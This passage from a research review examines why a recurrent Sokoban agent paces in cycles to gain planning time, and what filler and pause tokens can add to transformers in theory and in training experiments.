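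The state of the plan also fits both. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51.1% at the start of a cycle and 68.1% elsewhere, so the network's plan at the start of a cycle was a worse guide to where the boxes would eventually go. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The planned box routes also lengthened faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside them.

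On medium levels, the probe's score rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them. Taufeeque and colleagues took the steps outside cycles from the same points in time, but from levels where the agent was not in a cycle at that moment. Without this matching, the comparison would mean little, because plans improve fastest at the start of a level whether or not the agent is in a cycle.

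The network seems to plan in much the same way whether or not it is in a cycle, and cycles seem to happen where there is most left to plan. Plans improve faster during cycles, but this doesn't show that cycles speed up planning, because a plan that scores 51% has more room for improvement than one that scores 68%. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains on hard levels are almost equal, at about 2% per step.

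Steps also vary widely around these averages, and the distributions for steps inside and outside cycles overlap. The plan improves little in some cycles and quickly in many ordinary steps, so the rate of improvement doesn't show whether a particular cycle was useful.

### Replacing cycles with thinking steps

If the agent paces because it needs time to think, it should stop when it gets that time without having to move. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the cycles that began in its first five moves disappeared.

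The smaller, single-layer DRC(1,1) also makes cycles at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed about 60% of them. The effect is smaller, perhaps because each step does little for this network, though its plans are also worse in general.

In 2024, *Pacing Outside the Box* gave a higher figure, 82.39%, from a different measurement. For each cycle of N moves, the researchers made the network think for N steps just before the cycle would have begun, and checked whether the cycle still took place. The extra time therefore matched each cycle in timing and length, and the test included cycles from the middle of a level. The 75% figure comes from giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of every level and comparing the total number of early cycles, including any new ones it makes after thinking. The two figures are compatible, though they measure slightly different things.

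The 2024 account also concludes that the disappearance of the cycles "confirms" that the network uses them to form a plan, which is too strong. A cycle may depend on a near tie between two moves. If so, almost any change to the network's memory could change which move it picks and make the cycle disappear. The detour in the toy level disappeared after an edit to the activations on a single step, without any extra thinking steps.

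A better test is to look at what the agent does next. A cycle's only lasting effects are the time it takes and the change in the network's memory. If the time is what matters, replacing a cycle of N moves with N thinking steps should leave the agent's later play unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues made this replacement and found that, in at least 60% of cases, the game states that followed were identical for the next 30 steps.

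This criterion is demanding because 30 steps is enough to solve a typical training level and a single different move counts as a failure. The agent usually meets it, which is hard to explain if thinking steps merely disturb the network, since a disturbance would often send the agent somewhere else. In most cases, then, the agent plays the same way afterwards whether it walks in a circle or the experimenter imposes thinking steps instead.

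The result still doesn't show that the agent needed all N steps. A follow-up experiment could replace a six-move cycle with a single thinking step. If the agent then continued in the same way, the cycle was longer than necessary, and the mistaken detour would again be a good explanation.

The ResNet has no memory, so it can't benefit from a cycle in this way. If it always takes its most probable move, it will repeat the same cycle until time runs out. The DRC can leave a cycle because its internal state changes during it.

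### Making it cheaper to wait

The best evidence that training favours the extra time comes from an experiment in which the agent could wait without moving. Taufeeque and colleagues added a NOOP to the game's four moves and trained new networks for 800 million steps, with three random starting points. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a NOOP varied between 0.05 and 0.1.

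A NOOP leaves the game unchanged, so it counts as a cycle of one step. As the penalty for NOOPs shrank, the agents replaced much of their walking in cycles with NOOPs, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles stayed about the same.

This result is difficult to explain if cycles are only detours. An agent that follows half a plan and then changes course has to walk, and the option of a NOOP would not obviously change that. But if the agent benefits from extra time, a NOOP serves the same purpose as a cycle with a smaller penalty, so training should favour NOOPs, which is roughly what happened.

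The stable total is a little surprising for an agent that weighs the penalty for waiting against the benefit. By the simplified calculation, four NOOPs at half the usual step penalty lose the agent 0.42 points, compared with 0.61 for a four-move cycle, so waiting should be worthwhile on a few more levels. Perhaps the amount of waiting depends mostly on how long a plan takes to form, and much less on the penalty.

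The drop in the solve rate from 70% to 60% also complicates the experiment, since one would expect a smaller penalty for thinking time to help. One possible reason is that the smaller penalty makes a NOOP attractive even when the agent has nothing to think about. On a level it can't solve, the agent loses 3.25 points after discounting if it walks until the limit of 120 steps, but only 1.62 if it stands still at half the penalty per step.

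Hanna and Corrado exclude this kind of situation from their theory by assuming that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent might take thought actions just to put off a penalty. This is hardly a concern in the original game, where a step in a circle carries the same penalty as any other step. It is a concern when NOOPs carry a smaller penalty, and the agents may do some of their waiting to lose reward more slowly. This might explain part of the fall in the solve rate, if the agents learned to give up too readily, but differences between training runs could also have contributed.

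Even so, the switch from walking to NOOPs shows that agents trained on this game will learn to stand still when they could have moved, despite a penalty. It is less certain that they do so purely to plan.

### Cycles without a purpose

Once the agent has pushed a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable, planning can't help, but the agent often walks in circles until the time limit. Every move then carries the same penalty, so training doesn't favor one path over another. Taufeeque and colleagues rightly exclude this circling from their analysis. The agent fails on about a quarter of medium levels, and each failure can leave dozens of steps of aimless walking, which would otherwise obscure the cycles that happen while the level can still be solved.

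Other cycles come from a flaw in the plan. In one training level, the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It puts one box there, takes it off to make room for the other, then removes that one to put the first back, and repeats this indefinitely. The researchers compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planning programs that pursue goals one at a time and undo one while achieving the next. They report that such cases are rare.

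This level shows that the agent does not always cycle in order to think. It keeps returning to the same game states, and the extra steps never lead it to a better plan.

About a quarter of the early cycles remain after the agent is given six thinking steps. Some may occur on levels that need more thinking steps, and others may be ordinary errors. The published figures don't separate the two. It seems reasonable to treat pacing to gain thinking time as the usual explanation for early cycles in levels that are still solvable, but not as the explanation for every cycle.

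### In what sense is the pacing deliberate?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the cycles that disappear in the DRC(1,1) that the network makes them "deliberately". In a later paper, they write that the agent's policy "seeks test-time compute when needed". Both phrases could be taken to mean that the network notices its plan is unfinished, works out that more time would help, and walks in a circle to get it. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the extra time is useful.

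Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activations to detect whether the agent was pacing in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of 31.0%. Always predicting "yes" would score 12.8%, which implies that the agent was in a cycle in about 7% of the recorded steps. The probe therefore found some relevant information, but not much, and they think the network probably does not represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

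This test may have missed the most interesting cases. The researchers excluded the first five steps of every episode from the probes' data because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles start in those steps. The pacing probe therefore learned mainly from later cycles, which are more likely to include mistakes. A probe trained on the first steps might do better.

Even a successful probe would not show what the network does with the information. For example, the network might represent that its plan has gaps and have learned to make harmless moves in that situation, without any signal for "pacing" or "more time". That would be enough to produce the observed behaviour.

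The analysis of the weights also shows no obvious place where the network could weigh benefits against drawbacks. The network prefers short routes because of how its plans grow, not because it weighs the penalty for each step. Pacing could arise in a similar way, from how the network picks a move when it has no complete route. This is a guess, since Taufeeque and colleagues have not traced a cycle back to particular weights. They also can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan.

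In Hanna and Corrado's theory, training strengthens thought actions if more reward follows them, so an agent can form a habit of taking them without representing what they are for. The pacing may be deliberate in the sense that the agent paces because its plan is unfinished, and training has kept the habit because the extra time tends to increase reward. The thinking-step and NOOP experiments support this for many early cycles, but they don't support the stronger claim that the network has a goal of gaining time and chooses to circle in order to achieve it.

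*Pacing Outside the Box* compares the agent to people who pace. The comparison fits the weaker claim quite well, because people who pace while thinking about a problem usually haven't decided to do so in order to think better.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built agents that explicitly decide how long to think. The agents played real-time versions of games such as Pac-Man, Tetris and Go, in which the game moves on while the agent deliberates. The researchers trained a small additional network, a gating policy, that sets how long a planner spends on each situation. These agents did better than agents with a fixed thinking time or a simple rule for setting it. The researchers also found that an agent that naively plans how long to plan can become paralysed.

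A researcher can read the chosen thinking time directly from the output of such a gating policy. The Sokoban agent has no separate output for this choice, so it uses the same four moves to play the game and to pass the time. An observer who sees it step left can't tell from that move alone whether it is heading for a box or about to walk in a circle.

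## What can empty tokens add to a transformer in theory?

Empty tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Thinking steps instead give the Sokoban agent more sequential steps, because the same squares of the board pass through more layers. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly which problems a transformer can solve with enough empty tokens. Proving that a transformer couldn't solve the same problems without them is harder, and nobody has done it for the most realistic kind of model.

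### How a blank position can do useful work

When ten dots follow the question about silicon's atomic number plus 62, each dot starts as the same vector, which contains nothing about silicon. In the first layers, attention adds information from earlier positions, so a dot's vector can include both silicon and 62. Later layers process this information as they would at any other position, and might retrieve silicon's atomic number there. The position that produces the answer can then read the result through the dot's keys and values.

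Fewer positions in the question can do this work than its length suggests, because attention only runs backwards. The positions for "What is the atomic number of" cannot attend to "silicon", and the position for "silicon" cannot attend to 62. Only the positions after 62 can use the whole question. Without dots there are just a few of these, and each dot adds one more.

Ten dots are more useful than one only if they compute different things. Most transformers add a positional encoding to each position, so the network can treat the third dot differently from the fourth. Merrill and Sabharwal's default model has no positional encoding, but the network can compute each dot's position from the number of tokens before it.

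A dot's computation also has to finish at least one layer before the answer position uses it. In layer 30, for example, the answer position can use only what the dots had computed by the end of layer 29. Nothing a dot computes in the last layer can affect the answer.

### Counting the layers

The same timing explains why dots can't lengthen a chain of reasoning. If h(p, ℓ) is the vector at position p after layer ℓ, then

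h(p, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(p, ℓ−1))

where F stands for the computation in layer ℓ. Every vector depends only on vectors from one layer below. A chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one therefore climbs a layer at a time, whichever positions it passes through, and ends at the top layer. Dots add positions to this scheme, but no layers.

Written reasoning does lengthen the chain of layers. Once a model has written "14" and read it back in, it can use all its layers again to add 62. With L layers and T written tokens before the answer, the longest chain has (T + 1) × L layers. Each token carries little information (less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens), but it brings a result back to the first layer.

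A dot also enters the transformer at its first layer, but a fixed row of dots carries no results from earlier computation. If the model could choose how many dots to write, its choice of when to stop would pass on a little information.

The DRC(3,3) runs nine layers per game step, so six thinking steps add 6 × 9 = 54 layers in sequence. The table compares this with a 60-layer transformer that reads a 20-token question.

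| Network | Serial depth (layers) | Parallel width |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), no thinking steps | 9 | 100 squares |
| DRC(3,3), six thinking steps | 63 | 100 squares |
| Transformer, question only | 60 | 20 positions |
| Transformer, question and 100 dots | 60 | 120 positions |
| Transformer, question and 100 written tokens | 6,060 | 120 positions, the last 100 filled one at a time |

A layer in one network is not equivalent to a layer in the other, because a convolution mostly connects neighbouring squares, while attention can connect any position with any earlier one. The comparison is still useful because it separates the amount of computation from the length of the longest chain of dependent computations. A hundred dots add 6,000 layer computations to the transformer, far more than the 54 layers the agent gains, but they don't lengthen that chain.

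### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes in bits, passes them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and outputs one bit, for yes or no. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is roughly the time the circuit takes if all gates on the same level work at once.

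*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that circuits suit transformers because both compute in parallel at a fixed depth. The older classification of problems by grammars and automata better suits models that move from one state to the next, such as recurrent networks.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the classes AC0 and TC0, the depth must stay constant as n grows, while the size may grow polynomially, for example as n² or n⁵. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 circuits also have threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

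Parity, or whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s, shows the difference between AC0 and TC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits can't compute it. TC0 circuits can, with only two levels of threshold gates. Gate j on the first level outputs t_j = 1 if the input contains at least j ones, and 0 otherwise. The second level checks whether t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − t₄ + … is greater than zero. For the input 1011, the first-level gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. The alternating sum is 1, so the number of ones is odd.

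TC0 contains a good deal of everyday computing. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists integer multiplication, integer division and sorting.

Theorists often require the circuit family to be uniform, meaning that a simple procedure can construct the circuit for any input length. Without that rule, someone could build the right answer for each length into its circuit and so "solve" problems that no computer can.

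A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC0, with or without filler tokens. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the weighted averages in attention, and stacking a fixed number of such layers keeps the depth constant. Theorists knew about this limit before they knew whether filler tokens could let a transformer solve every problem in TC0.

### Enough blanks give exactly TC0

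TC0 allows circuits whose size is a polynomial of any degree in the input length, while the computation in a given transformer grows like one fixed power of that length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which also analyses models that mix attention and recurrent layers, gives this as a main reason why theorists struggle to show that a transformer without padding covers a whole circuit class. For example, a model that only compares pairs of tokens makes about n² comparisons per layer, which is too few for a problem that needs n¹⁰ gates once the input is long.

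Padding removes this obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, which answered a question Pfau and colleagues left open.

Their proof uses a 1990 theorem that every problem in this class corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "there is a position i", "for every position j" and "for most pairs of positions". Each formula has a fixed number k of variables, and each variable can stand for any of n positions, so there are n^k ways to assign positions to variables. The construction uses one blank for each assignment.

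Suppose the input is a row of ten digits and the question is whether any digit is larger than one that comes after it. The formula says that there are positions i and j, with i before j, such that the digit at i is larger than the digit at j. With n = 10 and k = 2, there are 10² = 100 assignments, so the model gets 100 dots. If both the dots and the digits are numbered from zero, dot 37 is responsible for i = 3 and j = 7. The computation then runs as follows:

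1. Each dot derives its i and j from its own number, by division with remainder.
2. It uses attention to fetch the digits at these two positions.
3. It checks whether i comes before j and the first digit is larger, and stores yes (1) or no (0).
4. To settle "there is a j", it averages the stored values of the ten dots that share its i. A single yes gives an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 is enough to detect it.
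5. It settles "there is an i" in the same way.

For "every j" the threshold would be 0.95 instead. For "most pairs", each dot would average all 100 values and compare the result with one half.

All the dots carry out each step at the same time, so the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on the length of the input. But the number of dots grows quickly. A row of 100 digits needs 10,000 dots for the same formula and would need a million for a formula with three variables.

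Ordinary language models need even more dots, because a position can't attend to later positions. Dot 37 can't attend to dots 38 and 39, which share its i. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by adding a copy of the whole row for each layer, with each copy attending to the one before it. With ten layers, the example would take roughly a thousand dots.

### Adding depth with loops

Merrill and Sabharwal also studied looped transformers, which run a block of layers several times before answering. Looping adds serial depth without adding parameters, much as a thinking step runs the Sokoban network's layers again. Transformers with polynomial padding and a number of loops that grows like log^d n can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC^d, the class solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows like log^d n.

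Loops can help a transformer work out, for example, whether a route connects two points in a network. If the model knows which points are within one step of each other, it can combine pairs of these connections to find all points within two steps, then four, then eight. A network of 1,000 points takes ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a network of 2,000 takes only one more. The rounds must happen in sequence, but within each round the model can check every combination of a start, an end and a point in between at once. A network of n points has about n³ such combinations, which matches the cubic padding that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for this problem needs.

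The repeated layers don't have to be identical. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that a transformer with the same number of separate layers can solve the same problems, though it needs more parameters.

Written reasoning is slower than combining padding with loops, but at least as powerful. With polynomially many written tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

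### When do blanks bring a strict gain?

The theorem about TC0 shows what a transformer can do with padding, but not that the same transformer would fail without it. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that some computations do require padding in models that store each activation with a fixed number of bits.

In the construction, pause tokens represent the parts of a circuit, with one token for each gate and one for each wire. Two transformer layers simulate each level of the circuit. The first copies the values of computed gates to the wire tokens, and the second combines these values to compute the next gates. The positional encodings specify how the gates are connected. With polynomially many pause tokens, such a model can solve exactly the problems in AC0.

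A circuit smaller than some fixed power n^k can imitate the model when it has no pause tokens. But for every k, AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits, so the model cannot solve every problem in AC0.

This proof allows a different set of weights for every input length n and doesn't require a rule for finding them. For uniform families, where one algorithm must produce the weights for every length, London and Kanade could only prove a gain with a fixed number of layers and up to 2^((log n)^c) pause tokens, which grows faster than any polynomial when c > 1. With c = 2 and logarithms to base 2, an input of 1,000 tokens could get up to about 10³⁰ pause tokens.

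London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens can't always make up for having fewer layers. For any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower model can't solve even with polynomially many pause tokens. This result also applies to models with a fixed number of bits.

If the number of bits per activation can instead grow with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens raise the model's expressive power to TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that the model is weaker than TC0 without them, because a proof would require much stronger lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits than anyone has found. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that unpadded models are weaker than TC0 if their vectors hold only about as many bits as they need to distinguish positions.

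| Bits per activation | No extra tokens | Polynomially many blanks | Polynomially many written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | part of AC0 | AC0 | P |
| growing like log n | part or all of TC0 | TC0 | P |

Blanks are provably weaker than written reasoning in the first row, because parity is in P but not in AC0. No one has proved either gap in the second row.

For inputs of ordinary length, the second row probably describes real models better, so the strict gain comes from the less relevant case. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, as in the first row, but that limit only matters when the input is long compared with the precision. London and Kanade note that testing this limit would take activations with fewer than log n bits, which at 32 bits means an input of more than four billion tokens. They considered training models with very low-precision numbers, but found the training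 unstable and the results poor.

### The gaps that are still conjectures

The claim that written reasoning can do more than dots depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P. Most theorists believe the stronger conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* relies on this stronger conjecture and links it to state tracking, which a model needs to follow a series of chess moves or the execution of a program.

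AI systems have settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. *Open problems in complexity theory*, an online list whose entries are marked as checked on 10 August 2026, treats a much weaker claim as unproved. The claim is that TC0 circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, an enormous class that contains NC1. A proof that even one NC1 problem is too hard for TC0 circuits, however the circuits are chosen for each input length, would also have proved that claim.

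Such a list can go out of date quickly. This one also included VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as an open problem. Anthropic has since published a proof by Claude that passed a computer check in the proof language Lean, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. That theorem concerns circuits that add and multiply, and does not directly apply to constant-depth threshold circuits.

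Another result, from an OpenAI preprint of 24 November on matrix multiplication, would come closer. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed what looks like a new lower bound in the preprint. If other specialists confirm it, a general Boolean circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, to check whether a list contains duplicates. That is only slightly more than n, whereas the missing separations would need bounds that exceed every polynomial.

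Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) announced no separation of TC0 from NC1 in the headlines of their blog, *Computational Complexity*, between 25 October and 19 November. They covered OpenAI's announcement of a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This is the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports, though the theorems about padding don't. Researchers are organising an independent review of the proof. If the review confirms it, a conjecture that much of the field built on will have turned out to be false, and the belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1 could be false too.

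### Two layers learning parity

London and Kanade had no proof for the second case, so they tested it by training a small two-layer transformer to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. One version answered immediately, another had as many pause tokens as input bits, and a third had no pause tokens but could attend forwards as well as backwards.

When trained on the right answers alone, all of the versions stayed at chance accuracy at every length. London and Kanade therefore added hints, which are extra training targets at the intermediate positions. For the version with pause tokens and the version that could attend in both directions, the targets were the outputs t₁, t₂, … of the first level of the threshold circuit for parity. The version that answered immediately could not compute these outputs, because only its last position has access to all the bits, so its targets were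 the parity of the bits up to each position.

With hints, the accuracy of the version that answered immediately had fallen to chance by 100 bits. The version with attention in both directions was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the version with pause tokens did even better. London and Kanade conclude that much of the benefit comes from having more positions with access to the whole input. They suspect that having separate positions for intermediate results also makes it easier to move information.

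The comparison with the immediate answer is not quite fair, because the two versions had different hints. The parity of the first 80 bits is nearly as hard to compute as the parity of all 100, while the threshold values are a real step towards the answer. The pause tokens still helped in the comparison with the two-way version, which is fairer because both versions had the same hints. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

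### From the theorems to real models

A common objection to these theorems is that Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, in which a position takes the plain average of the best-matching positions and ignores all others. Real attention gives every position some weight. It can approximate the ideal by sharpening its weights, but no fixed sharpness is enough for inputs of every length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* largely answers the objection by proving its equivalences with AC0 and TC0 for ordinary softmax attention too, as long as the sharpness may depend on the length of the input.

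Learning is a bigger problem, because the proofs don't show that training would find the weights they use. They specify those weights, and in London and Kanade's case also the positional encodings, so that each blank does its own part of the computation. The parity experiment suggests that training often won't find such weights without help, since the models learned only once the training data stated explicitly what to compute at each position. Pfau and colleagues had similar difficulty training models on 3SUM, a puzzle about finding three matching numbers.

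The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. No fixed number of layers is probably enough to find routes through networks of every size. But if each round of doubling takes six layers, 60 layers allow ten rounds, which is enough for about 1,000 points. A real model can therefore have enough layers to solve a problem outside TC0 at the sizes people ask about.

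The padding constructions, by contrast, use far more blanks than anyone puts in a prompt. For a 20-token question, a formula with three variables already takes 8,000 blanks. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open what a model can do if the padding can grow only as some fixed power of the input length, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* notes that the known constructions don't give the smallest number of blanks needed for a particular problem. So we can't predict from the theory whether ten dots will help a model add 62 to silicon's atomic number.

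## Can language models be trained to use empty tokens?

Researchers have trained small transformers to compute with dots, but on the hardest puzzles the models learned this only from worked solutions that showed what each dot could compute. Pause tokens also help if they appear throughout a model's training on ordinary text. An attempt to train a large existing model to use empty tokens better brought no lasting benefit.

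### Matching numbers with dots

When Pfau and colleagues studied this question in 2024, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than without them. Either transformers can't use filler, or these models had never learned to and the benchmarks didn't require it. To find out which, the researchers trained small models from scratch on two puzzles.

In the harder puzzle, 3SUM, the model reads a list of vectors, each a short row of digits, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10. This means that the digits in each column must add up to a number ending in 0:

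x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10), for three different positions i, j and k

A list of 12 vectors contains 220 triples. An attention layer compares positions in pairs, so a small transformer probably can't check all triples of a long list at once, although nobody has proved this.

Dots offer a way to split up the work. Take the four inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. They form six pairs, and each pair gets a dot:

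| Dot | Pair | Sum | Vector that would cancel it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

In one layer, each dot attends to its two inputs and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for a vector that cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. Here three dots find the same triple, B, C and D, so the answer is "true". With 12 inputs, the model has to handle 66 pairs instead of 220 triples, and it can handle them all at once.

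Pfau and colleagues trained a scaled-down Llama with 34 million parameters and four layers on 10 million puzzles. Half of the puzzles had dots before the answer, and the other half had the pair sums written out. A comparison model answered immediately and went through its training data 25 times instead of five. Both models learned the puzzle for lists of six vectors with three digits each. For lists of 12, the model with dots got 100% right and the comparison model got 66%, which is close to guessing.

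Only one of the two models had seen written pair sums, so they differed in more than the dots. A further test gives better evidence that the model used the dots to compute its answer. The researchers took a model trained on lists of 14 with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% at 60% of them, or about 110 dots, which is not far above the 91 pairs in a list of 14. On an easier version that a model can solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score, so the retrained layer wasn't simply benefiting from longer inputs.

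In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of vectors that add up to zero. A transformer can do this without filler, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the input by shifting every digit with one of ten sets of shifts. Only the last token of the question identifies the set, so the earlier positions can't undo the shifts.

| 2SUM-Transform | Best accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
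| Written reasoning | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Immediate answer | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler thus recovered about 90% of the benefit of written reasoning, but it was less empty than in 3SUM because the sequence repeated the disguised vectors with dots between them. The model may have benefited from having each vector nearby as well as from the extra positions.

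### Why training rarely finds the solution

When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, without the written pair sums, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed near 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. Mixed training had found weights that solve the task perfectly, but training on dots alone gives feedback only on whether the final "true" or "false" is right. Nothing in the training data indicates that dot 4 should add B and C, and if one dot happens to do so, the answer hardly improves while the other dots do nothing useful.

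Written pair sums provide this missing feedback at every position. They also suit the dots because each position always handles the same pair, whatever the digits are, and no sum depends on another. A model that has learned to compute a sum at a given position can do the same when the text there is only a dot.

In most written reasoning, by contrast, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues also tried solutions that adapt to the puzzle in this way, as a person's would. For A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, such a solution starts with triples whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10. A, B and C pass this test, but their second digits add up to 12, so the triple fails. B, C and D pass both tests. Because each step depends on earlier results, the same position in the text might hold a new triple in one puzzle and a second-digit check in another. A dot can't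 replace such a step, because the model processes all the dots at once, with no written results to determine what to compute next.

In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these solutions and dots did no better with dots than without. The remaining model scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it had probably learned to solve the puzzle largely without them. A parallel solution to 3SUM exists, but the models would have had to discover it themselves from examples that solve the puzzle in a different way.

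London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity. Their small transformers learned to use pause tokens only when each pause had a training target.

### Replacing written steps with blanks

One way around the problem is to start training with written steps and gradually blank them out. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that this can work for a hard version of parity. The input is a row of values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. The model has to work out which values belong to the subset, which stays the same throughout training.

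Answers alone are almost useless for this. If a model has found all but one of the secret values, the product of those it has found still matches the right answer only half the time, so the answers don't show that it is close. Kim and Suzuki proved earlier that, with answers alone, training by approximate gradients can't do meaningfully better than chance unless the number of examples or training steps grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

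Written steps remove the obstacle. With 16 secret values, the solution multiplies them in pairs to get eight products, multiplies those in pairs to get four, then two, then the answer. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this task with 30 input values, in four stages:

| Stage | Steps still written out | Steps replaced by blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
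| 4 | 1 (the answer) | 14 |

The error jumped at the start of each later stage, because the model could no longer read products it had relied on, and then fell almost to zero again. By the end, the model computed the first eight products at eight blank positions in its first layer, the next four in its second layer, and so on. It reached 100% accuracy without any written steps. The attention maps fit this account, since each position attended almost entirely to the two values it had to multiply.

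This proof covers training, which the theorems on padding do not. But Huang and colleagues built much of the solution into the network. They fixed which layer writes to which positions, stopped positions from attending to later levels of the calculation, and supplied a function that multiplies two values. The network only had to learn which two earlier positions to use for each product. Ordinary language models don't have this structure built in, and few written solutions divide so neatly into levels. The method also needs one layer per level, so it depends on depth as well as on blank positions.

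### Pauses in ordinary text

Goyal and colleagues used a less demanding method, training a model with pauses on ordinary text, without worked solutions. They inserted pause tokens at random places, making up 10% of each training sequence, and never trained the model to predict a pause. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a particular task) with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. To see which stage matters, they tested every combination of using and omitting pauses in the two stages.

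| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in fine-tuning | Result for the model with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | better than standard training on eight of nine tasks |
| no | yes | smaller gains on about five tasks, no gain or a loss on the rest |
| yes | no | clear gains on two tasks |

With pauses in both stages, the score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, and by eight points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The reported scores are for whichever number of pauses worked better, which inflates them slightly, but not enough to explain an 18-point gain. The model had also seen 10% less real text than the standard one, because pauses took up the space.

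Using pauses only in pretraining helped on just two tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from computation during the pauses rather than from generally better training. On GSM8k, ten pauses worked best, and the gain disappeared with 50. Ordinary dots gave a standard model no gain. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining makes a model "quick", so that it doesn't learn to spread its work over later positions.

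Pauses helped here without worked solutions, whereas dots alone failed on 3SUM. A likely reason is that partial success helps in text prediction. If a model uses a pause to gather slightly better information about the passage, it predicts the next word slightly better, and training can build on that. In 3SUM, a few correct pair sums barely improve the model's answer.

How the pauses enter the text also matters. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) improved Google's Gemma models through fine-tuning alone. They inserted up to three pauses after every token and made consecutive pauses distinct from one another, whereas Goyal and colleagues had inserted fewer pauses at random places. They suggest that these changes may explain the difference in results. Distinct pauses should make it easier for the model to perform different computations at each position.

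They also let the model influence when it answers. At each step, the model can give a special "don't know" output, with probability d, instead of predicting the next token. If t is the probability of the right token at a step, the training loss for a token with two pauses is

−log[(1 − d₁)t₁ + d₁(1 − d₂)t₂ + d₁d₂t₃]

The expression in brackets is the chance of being right, taking into account when the model answers. Training therefore favours a high d₁ only if later steps predict better. The usual method always counts the last step, even if the model was ready to answer earlier.

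Galashov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the larger Gemma model, it was 10.67 after fine-tuning without pauses, 10.36 with three pauses and the usual loss, and 10.13 with the new loss. The improvement is modest but almost identical across three runs. The model doesn't save any computation, because the researchers inserted all the pauses regardless, and the "don't know" output only determines which prediction counts.

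Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses can protect what a model already knows during fine-tuning, so a gain from pause training need not come from extra computation. They trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. Its loss on the first set rose to about 6 without pauses, but only to about 1.5 with a pause after each number. Both versions learned the second set equally well.

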